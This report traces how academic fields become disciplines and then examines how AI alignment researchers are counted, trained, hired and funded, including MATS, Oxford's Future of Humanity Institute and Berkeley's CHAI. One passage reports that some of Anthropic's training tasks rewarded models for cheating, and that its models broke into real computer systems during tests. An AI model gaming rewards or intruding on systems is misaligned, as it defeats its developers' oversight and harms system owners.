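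The Ford Foundation began making grants to Black studies programmes in 1969. According to Rojas, it favoured programmes that looked academically conventional over those that Black nationalists wanted to use as bases for political work. This probably made the field easier for other professors to accept. It also gave the foundation some influence over which kind of Black studies survived the 1970s, when student interest fell and universities had less money.

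Students wanted departments, not just courses, because a department can hire and promote its own professors. This mattered at Harvard, which agreed to create a department of Afro-American studies in 1969. By 1990 the department had only one tenured professor. A research centre in that condition might well have closed, but in 1991 Harvard hired the literary scholar Henry Louis Gates Jr. to rebuild the department, and it soon became one of the best known in the country.

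Black studies had no doctoral programme for almost twenty years, until Temple University opened the first in 1988. More than a dozen universities now have one. Most professors of Black studies trained in history, literature or a social science, and many hold joint appointments, so a second department also has a say in their promotion. The major is also small, which leaves it exposed to laws like Indiana's. In 2013 a survey of college websites led by Abdul Alkalimat of the University of Illinois found a formal unit, such as a department, programme or centre, at 361 of 1,777 colleges, or about a fifth. Many more colleges have such a unit than have a department of cognitive science or demography, but far more teach history or sociology.

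### The five fields compared

| Field | Who paid early on | Undergraduate major | Who fills the posts | Turning point | Today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | Macy Foundation, then military agencies | Almost none | Members of older disciplines | Artificial intelligence and computer science attract its topics and students from the late 1950s | Reabsorbed, with a few institutions abroad |
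| Computer science | IBM, federal agencies, then student enrolment | Nearly universal | Outsiders at first, now mostly its own PhDs | Departments replace service centres from 1962 | A discipline |
| Cognitive science | Sloan Foundation | Common, but other departments teach most of it | Mostly psychologists and others from the founding disciplines | The major spreads from the 1980s without new posts | Many programmes, a handful of departments |
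| Demography | Milbank, Rockefeller and Ford, then the National Institutes of Health | Almost none | Mostly sociologists by degree | Federal funding takes over from foundations in the 1960s | Lasting centres, mainly within sociology |
| Black studies | Universities under student pressure, and the Ford Foundation | Small, at a minority of colleges | Mostly PhDs from other disciplines | Student protest in 1968 and 1969 | Units at about a fifth of colleges |

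Abbott's account fits cybernetics and computer science best. Cybernetics had neither a major nor a job market for professors, and its members went back to their disciplines. Computer science got both and became a discipline. Cognitive science also fits, because other departments teach most of its major, so the major has brought the field few faculty posts.

Demography is harder to fit to Abbott's account. He expects some fields to stay between departments, and demography meets his exception for stable problems backed by strong institutions. But that exception could cover many fields, including any with a rich and patient funder, and it is hard to predict which funders will be patient. In 1960, the Ford Foundation must have seemed as reliable to specialists in Latin America as it did to demographers.

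Black studies poses a different problem for Abbott's mechanism, because it has kept departments for more than fifty years with a small major and few PhDs of its own. A university that closed its department would do little harm to its graduates' prospects in a national market for Black studies professors, so the mechanism gives the department little protection. The protection probably comes from politics, since a president who proposes closing the department can expect the kind of protest that created it. The department also protects itself, because it can refill its posts even when most of the candidates trained elsewhere.

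Student demand helped computer science and Black studies, the two fields that won departments in large numbers. Computer science students wanted jobs and Black studies students wanted a curriculum that took their history seriously, and universities had to find people to teach them. The Macy and Sloan foundations funded conferences and research, but this did not have the same effect, because researchers could meet and write papers without leaving their old departments.

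Timing may matter as much as students. American college enrolment more than doubled in the 1960s, from about 3.6 million to 8 million, and a growing university can open a department without taking posts from another. Computer science and Black studies both got their first departments in that decade. The Sloan Foundation's money for cognitive science arrived in the late 1970s, when growth had slowed. If so, cognitive science might have won more departments had the same ideas and grants come fifteen years earlier.

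We can't tell from these five cases how much each advantage mattered. Computer science had students, employers, federal money and good timing all at once, so its history doesn't reveal whether it could have done without one of them. Finding out would require fields that had some of these advantages but not others, such as one with eager employers and plenty of money but hardly any undergraduates, in a period when universities were not growing.

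## Who employs and trains alignment researchers

AI alignment has eager employers and wealthy donors but hardly any undergraduates, and it is growing while American universities are not. Companies, nonprofits and government institutes hire most of its researchers. Fellowship programmes, which pair newcomers with working researchers for a few weeks or months, provide much of the training that doctoral programmes provide in academic disciplines.

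### How many researchers there are

Nobody keeps a register of alignment researchers, so every total depends on whom the counter includes. The most detailed public count dates from September 2025 and covers technical AI safety, which includes alignment and other subjects, such as protecting AI systems from attackers. Its compiler searched for organisations with the help of an AI research tool, visited their websites and estimated how many full-time staff each had working on technical AI safety. The total was about 620, up from about 300 in 2022. The table groups these staff by employer and leaves out one duplicate entry.

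| Type of employer | Technical AI safety staff, September 2025 | Largest employers in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent groups | about 270 | Apart Research (40), METR (31) |
| Universities | about 130 | Stanford Center for AI Safety (20) |
| Companies that build leading AI models | about 90 | Anthropic (40), Google DeepMind (30) |
| Other companies | about 75 | Goodfire (29) |
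| Government bodies | about 50 | UK AI Security Institute (50) |

About a third of the nonprofit staff work for four organisations that largely run training, events or shared offices for other researchers. Fewer than 620 people work on alignment in the narrower sense, since around 100 of the 620 work for organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, which is only partly alignment, and another 20 or so work on security.

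The count has errors in both directions. It listed ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. It also left out many Chinese groups and people who work on safety at organisations that don't call it that. The same method gave about 490 people working on non-technical AI safety, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. That figure included 25 at a Cambridge centre, though a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

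A newer count, by Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson in March 2026, covers only safety staff at companies, according to Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026). Mentat gives the total as 373, or 3.4 percent of the staff of four AI companies, and points out that the tally does not define a safety role. It may include alignment researchers, policy staff and red-teamers, who attack a company's own models to find weaknesses. Mentat also cites reports of roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

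The 2025 list gave OpenAI only 15 people. Six months of hiring can't explain most of that difference, so the two counts must measure different things, and neither is a count of alignment researchers. The safest conclusion is that the companies employ between several dozen and a few hundred people on alignment, in workforces that run to thousands. Intelligibberish puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500 and its target for the end of 2026 at 8,000. If the company kept 200 safety staff while it grew, their share would fall from 4.4 to 2.5 percent.

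### From a first course to a job

No single qualification gets someone into alignment research, but people tend to take the steps in a rough order. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts the programmes into four stages of readiness. Its writer filled in the chart with help from an AI model, and at least one reader thought some of the placements were badly wrong, so it is best treated as one person's assessment.

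A newcomer to alignment research can start without anybody's permission by joining a reading group or a weekend hackathon. Next she can take a structured introduction, such as the alignment course run by the nonprofit BlueDot Impact. In the third stage she does her first supervised research, perhaps through SPAR, a part-time programme that matches newcomers with mentors, or takes ARENA, which teaches the engineering skills that alignment research needs. The last stage is a competitive, usually full-time fellowship. The best known are MATS, a nonprofit programme based in Berkeley and London, and the Anthropic Fellows Program, run by the AI company Anthropic.

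Applying to AI safety fellowships takes a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) reports spending about 22 hours on an application to MATS: four on the general form, thirteen on questions from individual mentors, two on a coding test and three on a trial task. yeedrag did not receive an offer, but could reuse much of the general form because most fellowships ask similar questions.

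Rejected applicants often try again. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, one of a set of unsigned analyses of MATS's records, found that 569 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. The post on rejections compared letters from more than twenty organisations and found that almost half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to applicants who have already finished its courses. Few programmes refer applicants they narrowly reject to each other. An academic job seeker sends much the same file to fifty departments, but an applicant to these programmes may have to take a new test for each one.

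MATS fellows join a mentor's project for ten to twelve weeks. The winter 2027 program offers each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. Some then stay for another six months or more. Fellows leave with a mentor who can vouch for them and often a paper, but no degree.

Fellows' outcomes after a training programme vary by year and by how they are counted. In December 2024, MATS reported that 61 percent of the 36 people in one of its extension groups were working full-time on AI safety within five months of the programme. But 33 percent were doing independent research, typically on a grant, and only 6 percent worked at technical safety organisations. Another 22 percent were doing a PhD, and 17 percent had not found employment. A fellow can therefore be counted as working in AI safety without having an employer, and the grant may last less than a year.

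### What employers ask for

A sociology department can start by asking for a PhD in sociology, but alignment employers have no equivalent degree to ask for, so they test for other things. The Anthropic programme has the lowest formal requirements. According to *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, applicants don't need a PhD, earlier machine learning experience or published papers. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming. Anthropic also looks for people who want to reduce catastrophic risks from AI and to work full-time on Anthropic's research.

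MATS receives enough applications to show which qualities help applicants get selected. *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the summer 2026 applicants through the selection process.

| Stage | People left | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screen by an AI model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's group | 189 | 8.6% |
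| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

An AI model also graded the applications that passed the screen. On the track for experimental research, by far the largest, it combined three marks:

$$\text{score} = 0.50\,m\,R + 0.35\,T + 0.15\,S$$

*R* is research skill, *T* is technical skill (half of it machine learning engineering, the rest software and mathematics) and *S* is soft skills. The multiplier *m* is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the research she applied for, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.6 if it is distant. An applicant with 80 points for research in a distant field would count as having 48, fewer than one with 50 points for directly relevant work.

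The formula does not include the title of an applicant's degree, but its multiplier favours insiders, much as a hiring committee in a discipline does. References also favour insiders. According to the MATS selection analysis (2026), a reference from somebody at an AI safety organisation helped applicants more than any other kind. A publication record was the most consistent signal across several years. Applicants from outside the field can get in, but it helps if they have already worked with people inside it.

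It is less clear that these tests find the best researchers. In the three cohorts analysed, applications explained 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in mentors' later ratings of the fellows. Scores on a standard coding test helped to predict who got in, but had almost no relation to those ratings. This is partly to be expected when a programme admits mainly people who did well on the test, because their scores don't differ much. A university department choosing a new professor has more evidence, such as a dissertation that took years and letters from people who watched the candidate write it.

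Employers hiring for permanent research posts are even pickier about whether candidates can do useful work with little guidance, because hiring managers complain that they have too few senior staff to supervise juniors. Some other posts do have formal requirements. Government institutes may need staff with a particular citizenship or a security clearance, and policy jobs sometimes call for a law or policy degree. Companies have also been looking hard for people with security skills, which few of the fellowships teach.

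### What the programmes say about their graduates

Programmes advertise what became of their graduates, and most of the numbers come from the programmes themselves.

| Programme | Reported outcome |
|---|---|
| MATS | 75% of alumni from before 2026 work in AI alignment, transparency and security |
| Anthropic Fellows | over 40% of fellows in earlier cohorts received a full-time offer |
| LASR Labs | 90% of alumni went on to work in AI safety or security |
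| Talos Fellowship | 70% of alumni (58 of 83), from a donation appeal |
| BlueDot Impact | 25% of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months |

MATS and Anthropic published the first two figures, and *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) collected the other three. The five figures can't be ranked because Talos prepares people for European policy work, while BlueDot mostly teaches beginners and doesn't define an impactful role. MATS itself gave an earlier figure of about 80 percent when it advertised its summer 2026 programme. Its newer figure of 75 percent covers a slightly different group and a differently worded set of jobs.

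Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. MATS, one of the more open programmes, had a 46 percent response rate to its alumni survey, and 30 percent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters sees the 30 percent figure as a warning, because people that keen might have entered alignment anyway. A later MATS survey had 123 respondents, and MATS advises treating the results as an upper bound, since engaged and successful alumni are the most likely to reply.

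A programme adds a researcher to the field only if that person would not have got there without it and nobody equally good would have taken the job instead. Alumni surveys address only the first condition, by asking people to guess what would have happened to them without the programme.

Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap test that uses records the programmes already hold. Most programmes score their applicants, and those just below the cutoff are probably much like those just above it. If the two groups' careers differ a year and a half later, the programme is the most likely reason. MATS could start with its summer 2026 applicants, of whom 126 had offers and another 63 were on the waiting list. These groups are small, so if 75 percent of those with offers and 60 percent of those on the waiting list ended up in the field, the difference would only just be statistically significant. Thomas-Walters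 would therefore pool several programmes.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field faster, and that AI systems may be only a few years from matching human abilities generally. He also said that mentors, whom MATS doesn't pay, want to choose the fellows themselves. This counts against assigning places by lottery, but not against looking up what happened to rejected applicants. Someone from ML4Good, another programme, made a better objection: most of the value may come from the top two or three people in a group, and comparing applicants just above and below the cutoff would not measure the effect on them. Thomas-Walters answered that such people were the most likely to succeed without help. The programmes' value depends on whether they would have, and neither side has evidence on that.

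Training programmes could also be useful without adding researchers to the field. An employer who sees MATS on a CV knows that a mentor chose this person from many applicants, and so has less screening to do. University degrees help employers in the same way.

### People trained and posts opened

The faculty reproduction number, R0, is the number of PhDs one professor graduates in a career. In American engineering it was 7.8. The nearest thing to a professor in alignment is a mentor. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. Over the programme's first four years, MATS counted 446 fellows and more than 100 mentors, or at most 4.5 fellows per mentor, about 1.1 a year. At that rate, a mentor would reach 7.8 fellows in seven years. MATS has now moved from two programmes a year to three, and a mentor who took on 1.2 fellows in each would reach 7.8 in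 little more than two years.

The comparison is loose because a fellowship lasts about three months and a PhD takes five years or more. A mentor can train many more people by teaching each of them much less. Some fellows also have several mentors, or already have a PhD.

R0 translates directly into job prospects only if a field's size is constant, and alignment is growing fast. A simpler approach is to compare the number of people who finish programmes each year with the number of posts that open. A field with *S* staff that grows at a rate *g* and loses a share *q* of its people each year opens about *S* × (*g* + *q*) posts a year. Weronika Żurek estimates that research programmes will graduate 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, a figure that Thomas-Walters also uses. Policy fellowships probably add several hundred more.

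The number of people counted in technical and policy AI safety work rose from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or 40 percent a year. The left column below covers technical work only and assumes that nobody leaves. The other two cover both kinds of work and assume that one person in ten leaves each year. The right column also assumes that the count missed half the people in the field.

| | Few posts | Middle case | Many posts |
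|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at the start of the year | 620 | 1,100 | 2,200 |
| Growth in a year | 21% | 40% | 40% |
| Staff who leave in a year | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Posts opened | 130 | 550 | 1,100 |
| People finishing programmes | 2,500 | 2,750 | 2,400 |
| People for each post | 19 | 5 | 2 |

Between two and nineteen people finish a programme for every post that opens, and five is a reasonable middle guess. Growth is the least certain input, because some of the measured growth may come from more thorough counting. For comparison, 7.8 engineering PhDs compete for each professorship in a field of constant size.

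These odds look much worse than the placement rates that MATS and LASR Labs report. Both can be right if the famous programmes take the strongest applicants and the others place far fewer of theirs. People who do two fellowships also count twice, and about one in nine alumni of nine well-known fellowships went on to another. Some of the people finishing in 2026 are students who will go back to their degrees.

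People who don't get a post in the field have good alternatives, as engineers do. They can write software or join company teams that build more capable models. Among about 650 alumni of the same nine fellowships, roughly 30 worked at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. In 2024 MATS listed two alumni on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Whether that is a loss to alignment depends on what they do there, but MATS did not set out to fill those jobs.

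The shortage is of experienced researchers who can supervise others, and three months with a mentor isn't enough to train one. Disciplines have the same problem in a milder form, because a new PhD has spent years learning to do research before she supervises students. In alignment, people mostly have to learn on the job, so the number of junior posts today limits the number of mentors in five or ten years. If AI systems take over more of the work that organisations now give to juniors, as some hiring managers expect, fewer people will get the chance to learn.

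### How employers move people and close teams

Companies can change the number of people working on alignment much faster than universities can. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Both men resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other research groups. Leike said publicly that the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

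OpenAI disbanded two more teams over the next two years, though neither did alignment research as this report defines it. The AGI Readiness team, disbanded in October 2024, advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI. The Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded in February 2026 according to Intelligibberish, was meant to keep the company's work in line with its aim of benefiting humanity.

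Anthropic used the same power to move staff into security and safeguards work. In early April 2026 its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, which took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Some researchers left the teams that train new models to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before its members could return to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic disclosed this on August 31, after incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests.

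Most of that was security work, but another decision that month directly concerned alignment. Anthropic had found that some of its training tasks rewarded models for cheating, and that its staff were creating new tasks faster than they could check them. It stopped all changes to the tasks for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. The company flagged problems in more than 10 percent of the tasks. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company admits it missed some faults.

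A university president who wanted 150 professors to work on security for three months would have to persuade them one at a time, probably with grants. Tenured professors choose their own research, and a university can't easily dismiss them for choosing a subject that has gone out of favour. The same rules would slow a university that wanted to do more alignment research, because it would have to wait for vacancies.

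Tenure protects researchers better than it protects their subjects, because a department can replace a retiring specialist with someone who works on something else. Company researchers don't have tenure, but they may not need it while demand is high. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI and led similar research there. The Superalignment team's work outlasted the team because other employers wanted the people who did it. But if the companies all cut back in the same year, alignment researchers would be worse off than historians in a recession, who can at least keep the tenured posts they already have.

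### Who pays for the nonprofits

Nonprofits and fellowship programmes depend on a few donors. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide make grants in AI safety, and these grants total hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Coefficient Giving doesn't fund some kinds of project, and an organisation it turns down has few other places to ask for a comparable sum.

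If one university closes its history department, historians can still apply to hundreds of others, but a nonprofit that loses its main funder may have to dismiss its staff within a year or two. Area studies declined when Ford Foundation funding fell, whereas demography gained lasting funding from the National Institutes of Health. Alignment has little comparable government support, since the UK AI Security Institute is so far the only government body in the 2025 list with more than one technical researcher.

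The concentration also limits what outsiders can learn about the programmes. Kidd said in his exchange with Thomas-Walters that Coefficient Giving has done several detailed studies of MATS's impact but has not published them. Another donor considering MATS would have to repeat the work or trust Coefficient Giving's judgement. Of the 17 programmes, only AI Safety Camp has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. It runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year and has never had a grant from a major funder. Kidd thinks this is no coincidence, because programmes that raise money easily have little reason to pay for an assessment. BlueDot, which has raised $35 million, does not explain how it calculated its 25 percent figure.

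AI companies also subsidize the nonprofit programmes without appearing among the donors. MATS's mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as from nonprofits. Because the mentors volunteer, their employers in effect pay for their time. If a company told its researchers to stop mentoring, the programme would shrink even if every grant continued. Company employees may also become donors. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, some of its employees will have large sums to give away, and the nonprofits that test its models could come to depend on its share price.

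## Alignment research inside universities

No university appears to have a department of AI alignment or to offer a bachelor's degree in it. Universities employed about 130 of the 620 people in the September 2025 count of technical AI safety staff.

### Professors, posts and courses

A professor who studies alignment normally holds a post in another field. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who leads an alignment research group at MIT, is in the department of electrical engineering and computer science. Jacob Steinhardt, who works on similar problems at Berkeley, is in the statistics department.

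Stanford had the largest university group in the 2025 count, with 20 people. Two of the three faculty directors listed in Stanford's *Our People* are professors of aeronautics and astronautics, and the third is a computer scientist. Aeronautics is relevant because aircraft engineers have long had to show that an automatic system is safe before anyone may fly with it. But checking that a control system stays within known limits is a different problem from finding out what aims a chatbot has picked up in training. The number of university researchers working on alignment itself is therefore probably well below 130.

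Universities advertise posts under labels close to alignment. Binghamton University's *Tenure-Track Assistant/Associate Professor AI and Society*, for a post starting in September 2026, listed "AI Safety & Trustworthiness" first among its areas of interest. Its examples were adversarial AI, platform integrity, bot detection and secure AI systems, which would have suited a specialist in fake social media accounts better than most alignment researchers. Stony Brook University's *Assistant/Associate Professor* advertised several computer science posts in what it calls trustworthy AI in the era of large language models. The University of Arizona's *Assistant Professor, Artificial Intelligence (Tenure Track)* (2025) offered posts in a college of information science to people who work on cybersecurity, or on trustworthiness, explainability or fairness. The University of Georgia's *hiring tenure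 track assistant professor positions* advertised one computer science post in AI security and another in system security.

Alignment researchers could apply for most of these jobs, but they would compete with people who study hacking, privacy or discrimination by algorithms. These few advertisements suggest that universities hire in this area through existing departments and describe the jobs with a broad adjective, though so few can't show how many such jobs exist.

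Britain has gone further with doctoral training. In 2019 King's College London and Imperial College London opened a centre for doctoral training in safe and trusted AI, funded by UK Research and Innovation, the national research funder. It took in groups of PhD students who share courses and events but do their research in the two universities' computing departments. The centre concentrates on symbolic AI, in which programmers write out facts and rules explicitly, which makes it easier to check what a system will do. Most alignment researchers study neural networks, in which programmers don't write the rules. The University of York has a newer centre of the same kind for the safety of autonomous systems such as vehicles and medical devices. Both centres show that a funder can create doctoral places in AI safety without a new department, although neither was set up mainly for alignment.

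A single course is easier to start than a degree, because a course needs one willing professor, while a major needs a dozen courses and people to teach them every year. Stanford has taught an introduction to AI safety for undergraduates. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, taught a course on AI safety at Harvard in 2025. If he stopped teaching it, Harvard would have no particular duty to find a replacement, as it would for an algorithms course. Students who take these courses still graduate in computer science or another existing subject.

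There seems to be no reliable figure for the share of alignment papers that university researchers write, partly because many papers have authors from both universities and other organizations. A well-known 2023 paper on defeating Go programs had eleven authors, including professors and students at Berkeley and staff of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that one of the Berkeley students had founded before he finished his doctorate. Crediting a paper to a university if any author works there would give a much higher share than going by the first author or by who funded the work. The share would also depend on whether "alignment" includes fairness and security, as it does in the job advertisements.

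### Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute

The best-known attempt to give alignment research a home in a university was Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, which other academics rarely treated as a research topic. The IT entrepreneur James Martin funded its first three years with a small part of his gift of more than £70 million to Oxford. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history by one of the institute's first researchers, who warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

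The institute belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and at first had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. They had to take whatever money they could find. A European project paid them to study the ethics of human enhancement, and the reinsurance company Amlin later paid for work on the risk that insurers all rely on the same faulty catastrophe models. Sandberg recalls that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills and fit in with the academics around them.

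Artificial intelligence became a main subject at the Future of Humanity Institute around 2011, when Bostrom's planned chapter on it grew into a book, *Superintelligence* (2014). The institute hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey. Many AI specialists doubted that the topic had any real science in it, so the institute's members began to publish at AI conferences. Jan Leike, later a leader of OpenAI's Superalignment team, spent time there before he helped develop the now standard method of training chatbots on human ratings. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough counts its staff among the first people to run experiments on alignment, when most of the discussion was still theoretical.

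Fame brought in much more money, as Sandberg's figures show.

| Source | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford Martin School, first grant and extensions | 2006–2012 | £1.3 million |
| Oxford Martin School, second programme | 2012–2014 | £1.2 million |
| Amlin | 2013–2016 | £0.9 million |
| Private donors | before 2016 | £0.76 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | £13.3 million |

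The table leaves out two research grants, one of them for €2 million from the European Research Council. The 2018 grant from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was about three times the first four rows combined, and the donation behind it was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff. FHI also funded doctoral students in subjects from law to zoology, but they belonged to other parts of Oxford, which would award their degrees.

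The Future of Humanity Institute never spent a large part of the £13.3 million because, according to its closing statement, the faculty froze its fundraising and hiring starting in 2020. Researchers left as their contracts ran out, and by June 2022 the staff was back to its 2017 size. Its AI governance group, which had become its largest team, left the university in 2021 to become an independent nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on April 16, 2024.

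### How far the Faculty of Philosophy explains the closure

The university has said very little. In a statement that Ough reproduces, it referred to regular reviews of "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and thanked the institute for its contribution to an emerging field. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was that it lacked the administrative capacity to manage the institute.

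Former FHI staff blame the faculty, whose rules they found slow. One administrator invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it once took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In 2020, FHI's Covid forecasters were offered money to extend their forecasts to the whole world. The university could not easily accept it, partly because the money would have gone to outside software engineers, so the extension didn't happen.

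Some of the friction had little to do with philosophy. Ough reports complaints about staff who used Gmail, travelled without risk assessments or forgot to cancel a SIM card that the faculty was paying for. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had worked there, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did FHI serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021. His resignation letter, which reached the faculty, criticized Bostrom's management and his neglect of relations with the university. Sandberg also concedes that the institute put too little effort into university politics.

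In January 2023 a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and Oxford suspended him while it investigated. In August Oxford cleared him of holding racist views and told him that the email was not the reason for the closure. The hiring freeze was by then more than two years old, so the scandal can't have caused the original quarrel, though it probably didn't help FHI's standing.

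The faculty's own interests probably mattered more than anybody's manners. A philosophy faculty needs people to teach philosophy. Bostrom complained that it replaces a retiring teacher of ancient philosophy with another one, but this is how departments keep going and give students the courses they came for. FHI's researchers had no duty to teach, most were not philosophers, and they eventually outnumbered the faculty's own members. Sandberg says that senior appointments of people from other disciplines were "nearly impossible to arrange". The philosophers would have had to vouch for a computer scientist whose work they could not judge and who would teach none of their students.

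The institute's employment policy also made it easy to close. Because Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss permanent staff, the institute hired people on contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30 percent of those contracts. This let Bostrom take chances on unusual candidates, but it also let the faculty close the institute without dismissing anyone, since it could stop new appointments and wait for the existing contracts to end.

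Moving might have helped FHI. It discussed a transfer to the physics faculty that never happened, and some of its staff suspected the philosophers of blocking it. FHI could also have left Oxford, but its staff valued the university's name. The governance group did leave and did well, which is the best evidence that the subject could thrive once it was free of the faculty. That evidence is limited because the group left with a strong team at a time when donors were eager to fund exactly that work.

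Two neighbours provide evidence on whether the Faculty of Philosophy was a bad host for such work. The Global Priorities Institute, which Oxford opened in 2018, used philosophy, economics and later psychology to study how to do the most good. Its work looked more conventional, as it published in mainstream journals and prepared young economists for places at universities such as Stanford and Chicago. In November 2024, Ough cited it as proof that a comparable institute could survive the faculty's bureaucracy. It closed at the end of July 2025 and does not explain why on its website, so the closure can't be attributed to the faculty. But the institute had the same weakness, judging by *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*, its advertisement for a four-year post for an economist in the Faculty of Philosophy.

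Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, by contrast, is doing well. It developed within the same faculty and has moved into a new humanities building that the American financier Stephen Schwarzman paid for with gifts of £185 million. The institute presents its subject as a matter of values and choices, which philosophers recognize as part of their field. Several of its members are philosophers with ordinary university posts who also teach undergraduates in the colleges.

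FHI was in trouble because it depended on the Faculty of Philosophy for every appointment and gave the faculty little it needed, not simply because it was housed there. Better diplomacy might have kept it open for several more years, but it would still have had to ask philosophers to approve each new computer scientist.

### Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley in 2016. He had joined Berkeley's faculty thirty years earlier, chaired its department of electrical engineering and computer sciences, and co-written the standard textbook on AI. Neither his job nor his department's acceptance of him as a computer scientist depended on the center.

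CHAI's central idea is that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. Its researchers propose what they call an assistance game, in which the machine's task is to help a person whose wishes it does not fully know, so it has a reason to watch, ask and accept correction. Researchers also look for hidden weaknesses in existing systems. The Go paper describes a simple strategy that beats programs far stronger than any human player, though Russell (2023) says in *Progress Report* that no human would fall for this strategy.

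In 2022 the center had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated professors and around 30 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, according to CHAI (2022). It had branches at Cornell and Michigan. CHAI's *Our People* lists ten professors, eight in computer science departments and two in psychology. Several work mainly on other things, such as health care, markets or public policy. The list is also out of date. One biography describes a July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming, and Anca Dragan's entry gives only her Berkeley post, although she has led safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind since 2024.

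The center is still active. It held its tenth annual workshop in June 2026, and the organizers planned to invite about 250 people, according to CHAI's *10th Annual Center for Human-Compatible AI Workshop* (2026). They asked for posters on fifteen topics, from formal verification (mathematical proof that a program does what it should) to AI ethics. Estimates of how many people worked at the center in 2025 range from 10 to 18, but they are hard to compare with the 2022 figures because they may leave out students and affiliates.

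CHAI relies on donors about as heavily as FHI did. By June 2022 it had received more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, compared with less than $1 million from two other funds combined, according to the EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence*. It did not hold its first government-funded workshop, which had 51 people, until October 2022. If the gifts stopped, the center would lose staff and probably some students. But its professors would keep their jobs and go on teaching computer science, and they could still supervise theses about alignment.

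The main difference between Berkeley and Oxford is who employs the researchers. At Oxford, FHI employed them and the faculty controlled the appointments. At Berkeley, the department employs the professors, and the center, CHAI, adds money, postdoctoral researchers and colleagues. The department also benefits because CHAI's doctoral students are its own students and publish in its field. CHAI's student researchers produced 32 papers between May 2022 and April 2023.

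The topic is less secure, because Berkeley has no obligation to replace Russell with another alignment researcher when he retires. The center has lasted ten years, but its founder still directs it, so its survival is weak evidence of whether it could outlast him.

### How a computer science department takes in a new topic

Computer science departments are relatively open to outsiders, with a quarter or more of their professors trained in other fields. This openness matters most to alignment researchers from physics, mathematics or philosophy. A typical candidate from CHAI already has a PhD in computer science, so a department can hire her without recognizing alignment as a new subject.

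Universities usually hire alignment researchers through broadly worded advertisements. UC Irvine's *Assistant Professor (Tenure-Track) Position in AI/ML* (2026), which opened in September, is for candidates with expertise in one or more aspects of the "broad area" of artificial intelligence. The department did not have to vote that alignment deserved a post. A candidate with the strongest papers can get the job for work on alignment, but also for work on robots or medical images.

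The committee then looks at publications. In most disciplines these are journal articles or books, but computer scientists treat papers at selective conferences as their most important work. The Computing Research Association, which represents North American computing departments, explained this to university administrators in a 1999 memorandum, because professors from other fields on promotion committees kept asking why computer scientists had so few journal articles. Russell, for example, lists twelve different papers under "Journal Articles" for 2022 and 2023, and seven of them appeared at machine learning conferences.

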